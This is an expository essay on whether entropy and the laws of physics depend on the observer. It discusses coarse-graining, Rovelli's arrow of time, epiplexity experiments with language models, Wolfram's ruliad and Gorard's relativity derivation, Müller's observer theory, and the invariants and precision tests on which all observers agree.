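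A being that tracked every molecule in a warm room with an ice cube in it would lump no microstates together, so W would always be 1 and the entropy would always be zero. It would have no use for a second law about its own microstates, but it would still see the ice melt. The room's entropy, and whether its disorder has increased, depend on how the room is described. The motion of the molecules does not depend on the description, and neither does the amount of work that a particular set of pistons or pulses can extract, which explains how Jaynes's two observers could settle their apparent disagreement. If the observer who had never heard of A2 borrowed the pistons, they would do 3.5 kilojoules of work for that observer too.

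The being could also confirm the main reason for the second law, which is that nearly all the microstates that would look to us like an ice cube in a warm room lead to a puddle. This is a fact about the microstates and their motion, although our senses determine which set of microstates it concerns. Goldstein and colleagues accept this kind of "anthropomorphic" element, and say that entropy is an objective answer to a question that interests human beings.

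Not every question of this form has a useful answer. Albert notes that any number of ways to divide up the microstates yield no simple laws of thermodynamics, and concludes that the way our senses do it is "no accident". For example, someone could classify the states of a gas by whether the number of molecules in the left half is odd or even. The answer would change countless times a second, and nobody could predict it from earlier answers. Temperature and pressure do allow such predictions, so an observer unlike us has good reason to use them, or something close to them, if it interacts with gases on a scale like ours.

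### Could the direction of time depend on us?

Rovelli agrees that his knowledge of a cup of tea does not cause it to cool. He thinks the relevant coarse description depends on how one physical system interacts with another, not on anybody's opinion. But he suggests that even the direction in which entropy increases may depend on us in this way.

The equations of motion, at least those of classical mechanics, work equally well in both directions of time. To explain why entropy was lower in the past, most physicists suppose that the universe began in an extremely special microstate. Rovelli proposes instead that the microstate is ordinary and our interactions with the world are special. He compares the increase of entropy to the daily rotation of the sky, which people once attributed to the motion of the heavens and now attribute to the rotation of the Earth.

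His example is a box of moving balls. Suppose it holds 100, and 50 happen to be in the right half at noon. Those 50 are painted yellow. An observer who sees only yellow balls sees them all on the right at noon and evenly spread out later. Only one left-or-right arrangement puts all 50 on the right, whereas about 126 trillion put 25 on each side, so entropy rises for this observer. The balls in the left half at one o'clock are painted red, which gives some balls both colours. An observer who sees only red balls sees them mixed at noon and gathered on the left by one o'clock, so entropy falls. If the direction of increasing entropy defines the future, the two observers disagree about whether noon or one o'clock came first, although they are watching the same motion.

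Rovelli replaces the painted balls with physical interactions. He adds a small ball for every possible subset of the large balls, and each small ball is affected only by the average position of its own subset. Almost however the large balls move, entropy will rise from noon onwards relative to some small ball. He conjectures that any sufficiently complex system contains subsystems like this. Life and memory need rising entropy, so he thinks it is unsurprising that we belong to such a subsystem.

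Albert objected that nature has only a few basic forces, whereas the box has a separate attraction for every subset. Rovelli replied that a few forces can allow countless channels of interaction. Human eyes, for example, extract only three colour variables from the vast variety of light waves that reach them.

A more serious difficulty is that whoever paints the balls must know where they are at noon, so the special starting state is hidden in the choice of colours. Rovelli grants that he has moved the puzzle from the universe to us, but thinks this makes it easier to explain. He has not shown that our interactions resemble those of the lucky small ball, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Eyes, thermometers and radio telescopes respond to very different variables, yet all show time running in the same direction, whereas most subsets of the balls would show no direction at all. *Pre-big-bang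 black-hole remnants and the past low entropy* (2018), a later work on the same proposal, concedes that it was not clear in what sense we belong to a special enough subsystem, and *The layers that build up the notion of time* (2021) still calls the idea "speculative but intriguing".

### Order that takes too long to find

The observers in these examples lacked a sense, an instrument or an operation. An observer can also have plenty of data but lack the time to make sense of it.

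Suppose a million boxes each contain one molecule, in either the left or the right half. Anyone who knows which half a molecule is in can slide a piston into the empty half and let the molecule push it back, which yields kT ln 2 of work per box, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. Whoever filled the boxes chose left or right using a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits that looks random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

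An observer opens half the boxes. If the seed is 256 bits long, those 500,000 positions almost certainly determine it, and the seed determines the rest, so in principle the observer could get work out of every unopened box. But nobody knows a way to find a good generator's seed that is much faster than trying the possibilities. There are about 10⁷⁷ of them, and a computer that tried a billion billion every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years, so in practice the observer can only guess the remaining positions.

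The positions have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program containing the seed and the generator can print them. Yet they look random to anyone without the seed. Cryptographers consider a generator good only if no efficient program can tell its output from true randomness noticeably better than chance. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length. Cryptographers rely every day on generators they believe meet this standard, but they have not proved that any generator does.

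The information theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948 ignores this difficulty, because it places no limit on computing. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limit into the definition. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to an observer. The observer's uncertainty about Y after seeing X is

H_V(Y|X) = the smallest average of log₂ 1/f(Y|X) for any method f in V,

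where f(Y|X) is the probability that f gives to the true value of Y. The usable information, or predictive V-information, is the amount by which X reduces the uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

For example, let Y be whether an army will attack on Monday or Tuesday, with equal chances, and let X be a long encrypted order that contains the answer. Without the order, the uncertainty about Y is one bit. An enemy with unlimited computing power can break the code, which reduces the uncertainty to zero, so the order carries one bit of usable information. If the enemy cannot break the code, the uncertainty stays at one bit and the order carries no usable information. When V contains every possible method, the definition reduces to Shannon's. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls it an "observer-relative generalization" of Shannon's measure and points out that decrypting a message increases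 the usable information. In Shannon's theory, processing the order cannot make it more informative about the day of the attack.

### Structure that only some observers need

V-information measures how well an observer can predict, but not how much the observer has to learn in order to do it. Finzi and colleagues separate these with a quantity they call epiplexity. They start from the total length that Queloz and Beckmann used, the length of a model plus the length of what it leaves unexplained, and allow only models that run within a time limit T. Among these, let P* be the program that makes

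|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X)

as small as possible, where |P| is the length of the program in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. The epiplexity is the length of P*, and measures structure. The other term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, and measures apparent randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for an efficient observer. A million pseudorandom bits therefore count as about a million bits of noise, although a 256-bit seed produced them.

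To test the idea on less extreme cases, they trained language models, the kind behind chatbots, on cellular automata. Each is a row of black or white cells in which a fixed rule determines a cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly, and there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, so the rows looked like pure noise to them. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly and learned a lot of structure. All three rules are equally short, so the length of a law is a poor guide to how orderly its consequences will look to a limited observer. Wolfram bases his account of the second law on processes like rule 30.

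The order in which an observer receives data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games. Some models received the moves first and then the final position, which the moves determine. Others received the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. Shannon's measure gives the same total information for both orders. The models that started from the final position predicted the games less well but learned more structure. In later tests, they were better at judging which side was ahead and about as good at chess puzzles as the other models. With very little computing power, the difference in structure disappeared, probably because the models learned only surface patterns.

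These measurements are estimates, because nobody can search through all programs. Finzi and colleagues instead train neural networks and use the decline in a network's errors during training to estimate how much structure it has learned. The simpler of their two methods typically gives figures several times larger than the stricter one, but both mostly give the same ranking of which data contain more structure. A different kind of learner might find patterns that these networks miss.

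The paper's most relevant experiment for the laws of physics uses rule 54 again, whose rows contain small patterns that travel along and collide. One type of network had to compute the final row directly, while another could work through the rows in between. When computing power was scarce, the direct network did better. With more computing power it learned more, apparently about the travelling patterns and their collisions. Beyond a certain amount, the step-by-step network suddenly overtook it and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the step-by-step network had found the short rule and now had enough computing power to apply it 48 times.

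So the weaker observer needed more laws than the stronger one, and its laws described different things. The two sets of laws did not conflict, because the short rule determines everything the travelling patterns do. Finzi and colleagues think such a sudden simplification is uncommon, and expect that more computing power will usually reveal more structure in natural data. A very short program that simulates the basic laws of physics might reproduce all of that data, but they think running it would probably take more computation than any physical observer could carry out.

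## Can the known laws be derived from the limits of an observer?

In the rule 54 experiment, a network's computing power affected which regularities it found but did not change the underlying rule. Two physicists have tried to derive the laws themselves from facts about observers. Stephen Wolfram starts with a world of unlimited computation and argues that limited observers inside it must see the main laws of twentieth-century physics. Markus Müller starts with an observer's present state and asks what that observer will probably see next.

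### Calculations without a shortcut

Wolfram's argument depends on what he calls computational irreducibility. Two of the cellular automata from Finzi and colleagues' experiments illustrate it. Under rule 15, a cell's next colour is the opposite of its left neighbour's present colour. Finding a cell's colour after a million steps doesn't require working out the rows in between. It is the colour of the cell a million places to the left in the starting row, because an even number of reversals cancels out.

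Under rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's colour if the cell and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. If the starting row has a single black cell, the colours at that position in the first eight rows are black, black, white, black, black, black, white and white, and the sequence continues with no evident pattern. Wolfram holds that the only general way to find a later row is to compute every row before it, and he calls such a process computationally irreducible.

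He also thinks that irreducible processes always have some features that an observer can predict without following every step. The pressure of a gas is one example. On his view, the laws of physics describe the predictable features that observers like us can use.

### Every possible rule

In Wolfram's model, space consists of points and the links between them. A rule replaces one small pattern of links with another. For example, a rule might look for two links that start at the same point, and replace them with four links and a new point, w:

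{x, y}, {x, z} → {x, y}, {x, w}, {y, w}, {z, w}.

Repeating such steps builds a large network. From far away, this network is supposed to look like smooth space, just as many molecules together look like a smooth fluid.

A rule often fits in several places at once. *Ruliology* gives an example with two rules for strings of letters, A → BBB and BB → A. Starting from A, the first step gives BBB. The next step can replace the first two Bs, which gives AB, or the last two, which gives BA. Replacing the A in either string then gives BBBB, so the two histories split and meet again. Wolfram calls a graph of all the possible histories a multiway graph.

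The ruliad is the result of applying every possible rule, in every possible way, to every possible starting state, forever. Wolfram holds that it can only be one way and that it contains everything, including every observer. In his view, a certain kind of observer takes a sample of the ruliad, and that sample looks like a particular universe with particular laws.

Dean Rickles, Hatem Elshatlawy and Xerxes Arsiwalla try to define the ruliad more exactly in *Ruliology*. They write it as the set of all U_r, where U_r is everything that the rule or rules r can generate. But listing each U_r separately leaves out how histories under different rules meet, which is part of what Wolfram means by calling the ruliad "entangled". They also raise what they call the realization problem. If the universe is a computation, something has to carry it out, and that computer would itself have to be part of the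 ruliad. They answer that observers convert abstract computations into apparently physical events. But observers are also abstract computations in the ruliad, so this answer doesn't explain what carries out their computations.

### Two features and three theories

Wolfram claims that the second law of thermodynamics, general relativity and quantum mechanics follow for observers with two features. They are computationally bounded, meaning they can do only a tiny fraction of the computation going on around them. They also believe they persist in time, although they consist of different points of space at each moment. Both features lead an observer to treat many different states as the same.

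His argument for the second law is the shortest. The molecules of a gas obey simple rules, but working out where they all go is an irreducible calculation. A bounded observer can't do it, so the observer treats the later states as random and sees order turn into disorder. This explains well why the later states look random to the observer, but not why the gas was orderly to begin with. Applied backwards in time, the same reasoning would imply that a half-melted ice cube had formed from a puddle, so the argument still needs the special initial state that most physicists assume.

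In *What Is Consciousness?*, Wolfram begins his argument for relativity with the fact that observers are part of the network. Suppose that the universe updates only one place at a time, sometimes a piece of the observer and sometimes a piece of whatever the observer is watching. The observer cannot notice the gaps between its own updates, because nothing in it changes during them, and it can detect only which events had to happen before which others. To form a coherent picture of space, the observer has to group events into moments, and a bounded observer cannot use a grouping so intricate that it follows every point. Wolfram concludes that such an observer must see general relativity, provided that the universe also has a property called causal invariance, which is a condition on the universe's rules and not on the observer.

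### Gorard's derivation of relativity

Wolfram had already drawn an analogy with relativity in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained in his *Book Review* that Wolfram was vague about how to get the Lorentz transformations, the formulas that convert one observer's times and distances into those of another observer moving steadily relative to the first. Gorard's *Some Relativistic and Gravitational Properties of the Wolfram Model* (2020) supplies the missing mathematics.

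He starts from the causal graph. Each application of a rule is an event, and an arrow runs from one event to another if the second uses something the first produced. For example, the rule AB → BA can swap the first pair of letters in the string ABAB, and it can also swap the second pair. These two events can happen in either order, by way of BAAB or ABBA, and both orders lead to BABA. A third event can swap the middle pair, giving BBAA, only after both have happened. In either order, the causal graph has arrows from the first two swaps to the third.

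A rule is causally invariant if every order of updating eventually gives the same causal graph. Observers can then disagree about which of two unconnected events came first, but not about the order of causes and effects. The same is true in Einstein's theory of relativity.

Gorard places the events on a grid with a time t and positions x, in units that make the speed of light 1. Two events can be cause and effect if the time between them is greater than the distance. Each observer's moments are parallel slices through the grid, and a moving observer's slices are tilted. For an observer moving at 5/13 of the speed of light, which is Gorard's example, the Lorentz transformation gives the time as

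t′ = (13t − 5x)/12.

One event happens at t = 0 and x = 0. If a second event happens at t = 1 and x = 4, its t′ is −7/12, so the moving observer puts the second event first. If the second event happens at t = 2 and x = 1 instead, its t′ is 21/12, and no observer can put it first.

These are the right formulas, but Gorard builds a good deal of relativity into his assumptions. Einstein used two postulates, that the laws are the same for all observers in steady motion and that all these observers measure the same speed of light. Gorard replaces the first with causal invariance and writes that his definition of lengths in the causal graph enforces the second "axiomatically". He also assumes that the events divide into successive moments and that the graph fits on a suitable grid, which not every causal graph does.

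General relativity also needs curvature. On a flat surface, the area within a distance r of a point is πr². On the Earth, a disc of radius 1,000 kilometres has about 0.2 per cent less area because the surface is curved. In a network, one can count the points within r links of a given point. If doubling r multiplies the count by about eight, the network is three-dimensional at that scale, and a small shortfall or excess measures its curvature. Gorard applies this to events in the causal graph. He argues that if the number of dimensions stays fixed, the most general condition on the curvature has the form of Einstein's equations.

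*Non-Vacuum Solutions, Gravitational Collapse and Discrete Singularity Theorems in Wolfram Model Systems* (2023) gives three conditions under which a Wolfram model rule is consistent with Einstein's field equations on large scales. The rule must be causally invariant, preserve the number of dimensions, and be weakly ergodic, which means roughly that its small-scale updates are irregular enough to average out. *Algorithmic Causal Sets and the Wolfram Model* (2020) points out that weak ergodicity is a much weaker requirement than the one in causal set theory, an older approach that scatters events completely at random.

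None of these conditions mentions an observer's memory, computing power or beliefs. In Gorard's derivation, the observer only chooses an order of updating. He suggests that computing power limits which reference frames an observer can construct, but leaves the formal argument to a later paper.

The conditions also assume what is hardest to derive, a smooth four-dimensional space-time with no preferred coordinates. David Lovelock proved in 1971 that Einstein's equations, with or without a cosmological constant, are the only ones of a broad and natural kind in four dimensions. A theory that produces such a space-time therefore needs little more to reach general relativity. Wolfram's theory does not yet explain the number of dimensions. He wonders whether some feature of observers makes us see space as three-dimensional, but does not identify one.

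*Ruliology* offers a reason to expect causal invariance. Because the ruliad contains every rule, it must contain the rules needed to bring diverging histories back together. But this shows only that histories can meet again, a property called confluence. According to *Hypergraph Discretization of the Cauchy Problem in General Relativity* (2021), confluence is generally necessary for causal invariance but does not guarantee it. Gorard adds that histories may take arbitrarily long to meet, so an observer with a finite life might never see it happen. *Ruliology*'s argument also gives no reason to expect the other two conditions.

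### Observers who branch

For quantum mechanics, Wolfram uses the multiway graph, which represents the possible histories of the universe. If the universe follows all of them, an observer's brain branches too. He arranges the states that exist at one moment in "branchial space", where two states are close together if they share a recent ancestor. An observer covers many branches at once, as a piston covers many molecules. Because the observer believes it is a single continuing self, it treats those branches as one and experiences one history with definite outcomes. Those outcomes depend on the observer's position in branchial space.

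Quantum mechanics involves many histories, but it also has an exact rule for combining them. When light passes through two slits, dark bands appear on a screen where the contributions of the two paths cancel, as +½ and −½ add to zero. Counting histories in a graph gives only positive numbers, which cannot cancel. Wolfram proposes that position in branchial space acts like phase, the quantity that determines whether paths cancel or reinforce each other. The model would have to use this proposal to explain the dark bands, because a belief in a single self does not produce them. The model also lacks its own account of probability, and *Ruliology* suggests borrowing one from defenders of Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation.

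Aaronson's review raised a stronger objection to the 2002 version, which had one definite history and hidden links between distant particles. He argued that no such model could fit both relativity and the observed correlations between entangled particles. This argument doesn't apply to the multiway graph, because it doesn't have a single history.

### What the two features leave out

None of these derivations predicts a new number that experimenters could measure. Gorard estimates that the steps of the causal graph are at most about 10⁻³⁵ metres long, around 10¹⁶ times smaller than the distances the Large Hadron Collider can explore. Wolfram accepts that he has not derived the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles. He suspects that some of its constants depend on what observers are like. Eddington hoped to show the same for the fine-structure constant.

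Wolfram makes one suggestion that conflicts with standard quantum theory. He thinks an observer has to do work to combine the branches of a quantum computation, and that this work will tend to be at least comparable to the work the quantum computer saved. In the standard theory, a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers far too large for known methods on ordinary computers, and reading out the answer would be easy. If someone builds such a machine and it works, Wolfram's suggestion is wrong.

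Wolfram admits that his account of observers looks circular. An observer is made of different elements from moment to moment, so it persists only if someone counts the successive patterns as the same, and that someone is the observer. Boundedness raises a similar difficulty, because saying that different states lead to "the same" state already assumes a way of deciding which states are the same. He hopes that size will resolve this circularity, since observers like us contain enough elements for stable averages but are tiny compared with the ruliad. But size does not determine which states to group together. An observer who tracked whether the number of molecules in half a cylinder was odd or even could be exactly as large as one who tracked the pressure.

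*Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers*, which Rickles, Elshatlawy and Arsiwalla wrote with Alexander Blum, defines an observer more exactly. A minimal observer has six parts, (X, Y, Z, f, g, B). X is the set of its internal states, Y the set of its possible inputs and Z the set of its possible actions. The function f determines the next state from the current state and the input, g determines an action from the state, and B is the boundary between the observer and its surroundings. The observer's actions must also affect its later inputs.

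A thermostat qualifies as an observer. Its inputs are "cold" and "hot", its states are "on" and "off", and it changes its next input by running the heater. An electron does not qualify, they argue, because it has no internal mechanism that updates its state in response to measured input. The definition requires at least one possible input, but it should require at least two, because a sensor with only one possible reading would detect nothing.

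The repaired definition is usable, but no law of physics follows from it. It is also still circular, because Elshatlawy and colleagues define an observer partly by the distinction between inside and outside, and they hold that there is no clear distinction between the two without an observer.

A more serious problem is that the ruliad, if it contains every computation, contains a detailed simulation of a world in which Newton's laws hold and nothing limits how fast a signal can travel. Suppose the simulation includes people. Their brains are limited and they believe that they persist, so they have both of Wolfram's features, but they would never find evidence of relativity. The two features alone therefore cannot imply relativity. Wolfram expects to add further features of observers like us, and these might exclude the Newtonian people. He could also say that such people are extremely rare,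 but then he would need a way to measure how common different observers are in the ruliad.

### Müller's observers

*Law without law* (Müller, 2019) bases its theory on a measure of this general kind. It represents everything an observer currently perceives and remembers, consciously or not, as a finite string of bits. At each step the observer gains one bit, and the theory gives the chance that it will be a 0 or a 1. The theory assumes no external world and no laws of physics.

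The chances come from algorithmic probability. Suppose someone writes a computer program by tossing a coin for each bit. A given program of 20 bits then comes up about once in a million attempts. The algorithmic probability of a string x is the chance that the output of such a random program begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that print x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits, and a program may go on to print more after x. If a 100-bit program prints a million zeros, the probability of that string is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A record of 1,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, so its probability is far smaller, somewhere near 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. For an observer in state x, the chance that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) divided by M(x0) + M(x1). Observers are therefore likely to see whatever continues their past in a way that a short program could produce.

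Müller means these as real chances, not as beliefs. In his example, an insect crawling across the edge of a table has a high chance of falling next, even if it is too simple to expect anything. What an observer will see does not depend on how much it can compute.

The chance of each value of the next bit depends on the programming language, and a suitable language can make it almost anything. Müller therefore counts only results that hold in every language as predictions.

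One such result applies to any pattern that a program can check and that can always continue. If the pattern has held at every step so far, the chance that it holds at the next step approaches certainty as the number of steps grows. For an observer who has received only 1s, the chance that the next bit is 0 after n steps is on the order of 1/n for most n. The theorem also covers grue-like patterns such as "the last bit is 1 up to step N and 0 afterwards". But patterns with shorter descriptions tend to become reliable sooner, so an observer who reaches step N should still expect another 1.

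Müller proves something similar for laws that give only probabilities, as quantum mechanics does. If the shortest description of a law takes K bits, there is a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ that the observer's chances will converge on those the law gives. Ten extra bits make this minimum about a thousand times smaller. After convergence, the observer can make good predictions by imagining an external world that follows the law. Tracing that world backwards leads to a simple starting state, which Müller likens to the Big Bang. He does not know whether every observer converges on some law, but assumes it in the rest of his argument.

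Müller then asks whether different observers share a world. Suppose Alice meets Bob, and the law of her world makes it almost certain that she will see him watch the sun rise tomorrow. Bob's own state also determines a chance that he will see the sunrise, and the postulates don't require the two chances to be equal. Müller proves that they converge as Bob gathers information, provided he survives forever and never forgets anything. When Bob has gathered little information, the chances can differ widely, and Müller then calls the Bob whom Alice sees a "probabilistic zombie".

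### How far this is from a particular law

Real observers forget most of what they perceive. Müller's theory does not account for this, which he considers a defect. His argument about quantum mechanics requires probabilities that allow for forgetting, but he does not yet know how to define them.

That argument concerns Bell tests, in which two distant experimenters each choose between two measurements on a pair of particles. If causes in the particles' shared past explain all the results, a certain combination of the correlations cannot exceed 2. Quantum theory allows values up to 2√2, about 2.83, and real experiments have exceeded 2. Müller imagines that after half of the runs one experimenter, Alice, returns to exactly the state she was in before the run, with no memory of it. The runs she remembers are a biased sample, and in his example they give a value of 4. Forgetting can therefore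 raise the value above the classical limit of 2, but here it also exceeds the quantum limit, and the theory doesn't explain why the limit in nature is 2.83.

Müller does not claim to derive any particular law. In his theory, chance partly determines which law an observer ends up with, and it could be Newton's laws or the rules of a video game. The theory does not imply that the external world has anything like space, and he says it will not help in the search for a quantum theory of gravity.

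Wolfram and Müller both assume that computation can reproduce every physical process, so finding one that no computer could imitate would count against both theories. Evidence that the laws differ between observers in steady motion would count against causal invariance, and so against Wolfram's route to relativity. It would not count against the ruliad, which contains every other computation too. Müller's theorems describe the long run, and for any finite record there is a language that makes it likely, so no finite set of observations could strictly contradict them.

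Wolfram and Müller also disagree about whether different observers would have different laws. Wolfram uses an observer's limits to select the laws, and *Ruliology* accepts that different observers could discover different ones. Müller doesn't use those limits. If his theorem applies, two observers come to share a world even if one can compute far more than the other.

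## What would every observer have to agree on?

Müller's observers come to share a world only in the long run, and only if his postulates are right. Physicists have more direct reasons to think that all observers share a world. The simplest is that some quantities have the same value for everyone who measures them.

### Time, distance and the interval

Observers who move past each other disagree about times and distances, but they agree about one combination of the two. Suppose two lamps flash, and Alice measures 5 seconds and 4 light-seconds between the flashes (a light-second is the distance light covers in a second). Bob flies past her towards the second lamp at three fifths of the speed of light. The Lorentz transformation turns her time t and distance x into his:

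t′ = (5t − 3x)/4 and x′ = (5x − 3t)/4.

Carol flies the other way at the same speed, which changes the minus signs to plus signs.

| Observer | Time between flashes | Distance between flashes | √(time² − distance²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob | 3.25 | 1.25 | 3 |
| Carol | 9.25 | 8.75 | 3 |

Physicists call the quantity in the last column the interval. All three observers get the same value because

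t′² − x′² = [(5t − 3x)² − (5x − 3t)²]/16 = (16t² − 16x²)/16 = t² − x²,

and the terms cancel in the same way at every speed. The interval also has a simple meaning here. A clock that travelled steadily from the first flash to the second would advance by 3 seconds, and all three observers could read its dial.

In *Invariances* (2001), the philosopher Robert Nozick drew on examples like this to propose that a fact is objective if it stays the same under all admissible transformations. Reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, Colin McGinn objected that times and distances depend on motion but not on minds. Bob's 3.25 seconds is as public as the interval, since an unattended clock would record it and Alice can calculate it. McGinn also found the choice of transformations arbitrary. Nozick counts a bottle's shape as objective because moving the bottle doesn't change it. But denting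 the bottle changes its shape and not its position, so by the same reasoning position would be objective and shape would not.

Halvorson (2023), in *Invariance and ontology in relativistic physics*, also resists the step from "invariant" to "real". In his example, three blue lights form an equilateral triangle for Bob, who moves along with them. If Alice moves at three fifths of the speed of light towards the middle of one side, and each side is 10 metres long for Bob, that side is still 10 metres long for her but the other two are about 8.5 metres. So "There is an equilateral triangle" is true in Bob's frame and false in Alice's. Halvorson compares the Lorentz transformation to the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, since both translate one correct description into another. Alice and Bob can therefore agree about everything once they say whose measurements they mean.

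A further objection is that people rely on their own theories to decide which quantities are invariant. Before Einstein, physicists converted between moving observers with t′ = t and x′ = x − vt, where v is the relative speed. Those formulas leave the time between events unchanged but alter the interval, so someone applying Nozick's view in 1850 would have called Alice's 5 seconds the objective fact.

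But experiments can decide between the two sets of formulas. A muon, a heavier relative of the electron, lasts 2.2 millionths of a second on average when it is at rest. *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments* (Gabrielse and Venanzoni, 2025) describes a storage ring in which muons travel at almost the speed of light and last 64 millionths of a second by the laboratory's clocks. The older formulas give 2.2 millionths of a second in both cases. So physicists did not choose the interval freely, although a later theory could still replace it.

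The laws of physics usually keep the same form for every observer, even though the quantities in their equations change. Suppes's *Invariance, Symmetry and Meaning* examines why the fundamental equations are only covariant in this sense, rather than fully invariant.

### Numbers without units

Some numbers do not depend on motion or on units. A proton has a mass of about 1.673 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms and an electron about 9.109 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms. Both figures change if someone measures in pounds, but the proton is still about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron. The ratio of the muon's mass to the electron's, about 207, and the fine-structure constant, α, are also numbers of this kind.

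Two civilisations could compare these numbers by radio without exchanging a standard kilogram. But, as with Planck's units, they would first need to have chosen the same quantities, and a civilisation that described matter in other terms might never have calculated the proton-to-electron mass ratio, about 1,836. It could still observe the ratio's effects. For example, the wavelengths of light from hydrogen and deuterium, a heavier kind of hydrogen, differ by about one part in 3,700, and that difference would change if the ratio did. Any observers who calculate the ratio will therefore get the same number, but some may never calculate it.

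### The absolute conception

Bernard Williams tried to describe what a physics free of such local interests would be like. In a 1978 book on Descartes, he argued that knowledge is of "what is there anyway", whether or not anybody knows it. He later illustrated the idea in the London Review of Books with the Moon. One can say that it has an uneven surface, parts of which reflect more sunlight than others, that it looks like a man's face, or that it looks like your Uncle Henry. All three descriptions may be true, but each needs more local knowledge than the one before. Williams's ideal, which he called the absolute conception of the world, is a description that needs no local knowledge, so any investigator could use it, human or not.

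Descartes relied on God to guarantee that people could reach such a description. Cottingham, in *Pure Enquiry, the Absolute Conception, and Convergence*, explains that Williams relied instead on the American philosopher Charles Peirce's idea that inquirers who start from different places will eventually tend towards the same opinion. Williams thought that science could bring them to agreement because its concepts do not reflect anyone's tastes or sense organs.

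In *Objectivity and the Science/Ethics Distinction*, Hilary Putnam accepted that equations accumulate but saw no evidence that science is heading for a single picture. Newton's equation for a body's gravitational field is still approximately right under the conditions where people first used it. But general relativity completely changed the picture behind it, and another theory may change that picture again. Even within one theory, physicists can describe the same quantum system as a combination of particle interactions or of field states. Putnam thought science could go on improving its predictions forever without settling on what the world is made of.

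Williams replied that if extraterrestrials were doing well without quantum theory, we would try to explain their theory in terms of ours, or ours in terms of theirs, and would be puzzled if we failed. On Putnam's view, he complained, their different physics should surprise us no more than different food or fashions. Williams's argument is a good reason to think that a successful alien physics would need explaining, but it doesn't show that the explanation would lead to one shared picture. Putnam had already granted that the equations would converge, and equations are a large part of what people mean by the laws of physics.

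### A prediction good to twelve digits

The best evidence that physics has captured something real is the accuracy of some of its predictions. An electron acts as a tiny magnet, and physicists write its strength as a pure number, g/2. Paul Dirac's 1928 equation gives exactly 1. Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged particles, adds a correction of about a thousandth, called the anomaly. Physicists calculate most of it as a series in powers of α/π. The first term is α/2π, or about 0.0011614. Later terms are smaller and much harder to calculate, and the fifth involves 12,672 diagrams, each representing an integral.

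To measure the anomaly, Gerald Gabrielse's team held a single electron for months in a cavity about 14 millimetres across. In a magnetic field of 5.3 tesla, the direction of the electron's spin turns about 149 billion times a second, while the electron itself circles slightly less often. The two rates differ by about 173 million turns a second. Dividing this difference by the rate of circling gives the anomaly, about 0.00116. The team repeated the measurement at 11 field strengths and obtained

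g/2 = 1.00115965218059,

with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits. According to *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment* (2022), they worked blind to earlier measurements and predictions, so, unlike Eddington, they could not have adjusted their result to fit the expected answer.

The prediction needs a value of α from another experiment. Physicists get one by measuring how fast an atom recoils when it absorbs light, which gives the ratio of Planck's constant to the atom's mass. *The fine structure constant* (2025) explains how they combine that ratio with other measured constants to find α. The two most precise results disagree. *Electron g-2 Foreshadowing Discoveries at FCC-ee* (2023) gives 1/α as 137.035999206 from rubidium atoms and 137.035999046 from caesium atoms, a difference of 5.5 standard deviations.

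Because of this conflict, Gabrielse and Venanzoni say only that theory and measurement agree to about 0.7 parts in a trillion, although the measurement is several times more precise than that. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) gives a predicted anomaly of 0.00115965218023. This differs from the measured value by 2.3 standard deviations, which still counts as good agreement.

A number picked at random between 1 and 2 would come within 0.7 trillionths of the measured value about once in 700 billion tries. In 1975 Putnam himself argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. The electron is strong evidence for this, because atoms recoiling from light and an electron circling in a trap have little in common except the theory that connects them. According to *100 years of spin* (2026), one can also take the agreement to show that the electron's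 charge extends over less than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres, which is far smaller than a proton.

### Theories nobody has thought of

Newton's theory had striking successes too. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used it to calculate where an unseen planet must be to explain irregularities in Uranus's motion, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Yet Newton's theory includes a force that acts instantly across empty space, and general relativity has no such force.

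Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly overlooked theories that fitted their evidence as well as the ones they accepted. The evidence astronomers had in 1846, for example, fitted general relativity as well as it fitted Newton's theory, but nobody had conceived of general relativity. Stanford thinks we are probably overlooking such theories now. If he is right, a different kind of mind might think of one of them first.

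The philosopher John Norton rejects this challenge. In *Uniqueness* he describes how competition between theories tends to produce a winner. For example, dowsers who searched for water competed with sceptics from the sixteenth century onwards, and each advance by the sceptics made the next one easier, until the case for dowsing collapsed. But both sides knew both views, so the example is little help with theories that nobody has thought of.

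Any alternative theory would have to reproduce the successful predictions of the theory it replaced. General relativity gives almost exactly Newton's results for slow planets in weak gravity, and whatever replaces quantum electrodynamics will have to give 1.001159652180 for the electron's magnetic moment, measured in Bohr magnetons. Structural realists conclude that science discovers how things are related, even when it is wrong about what the things are.

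Their favourite example comes from optics. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel treated light as a vibration in an elastic ether and worked out how much of it glass reflects. For light that strikes the surface head-on, the fraction is ((n − 1)/(n + 1))², where n is the refractive index. Ordinary glass has an n of 1.5, so its surface reflects 4 per cent. James Clerk Maxwell later explained light in terms of electric and magnetic fields, and physicists eventually gave up the ether, but Fresnel's equations stayed the same.

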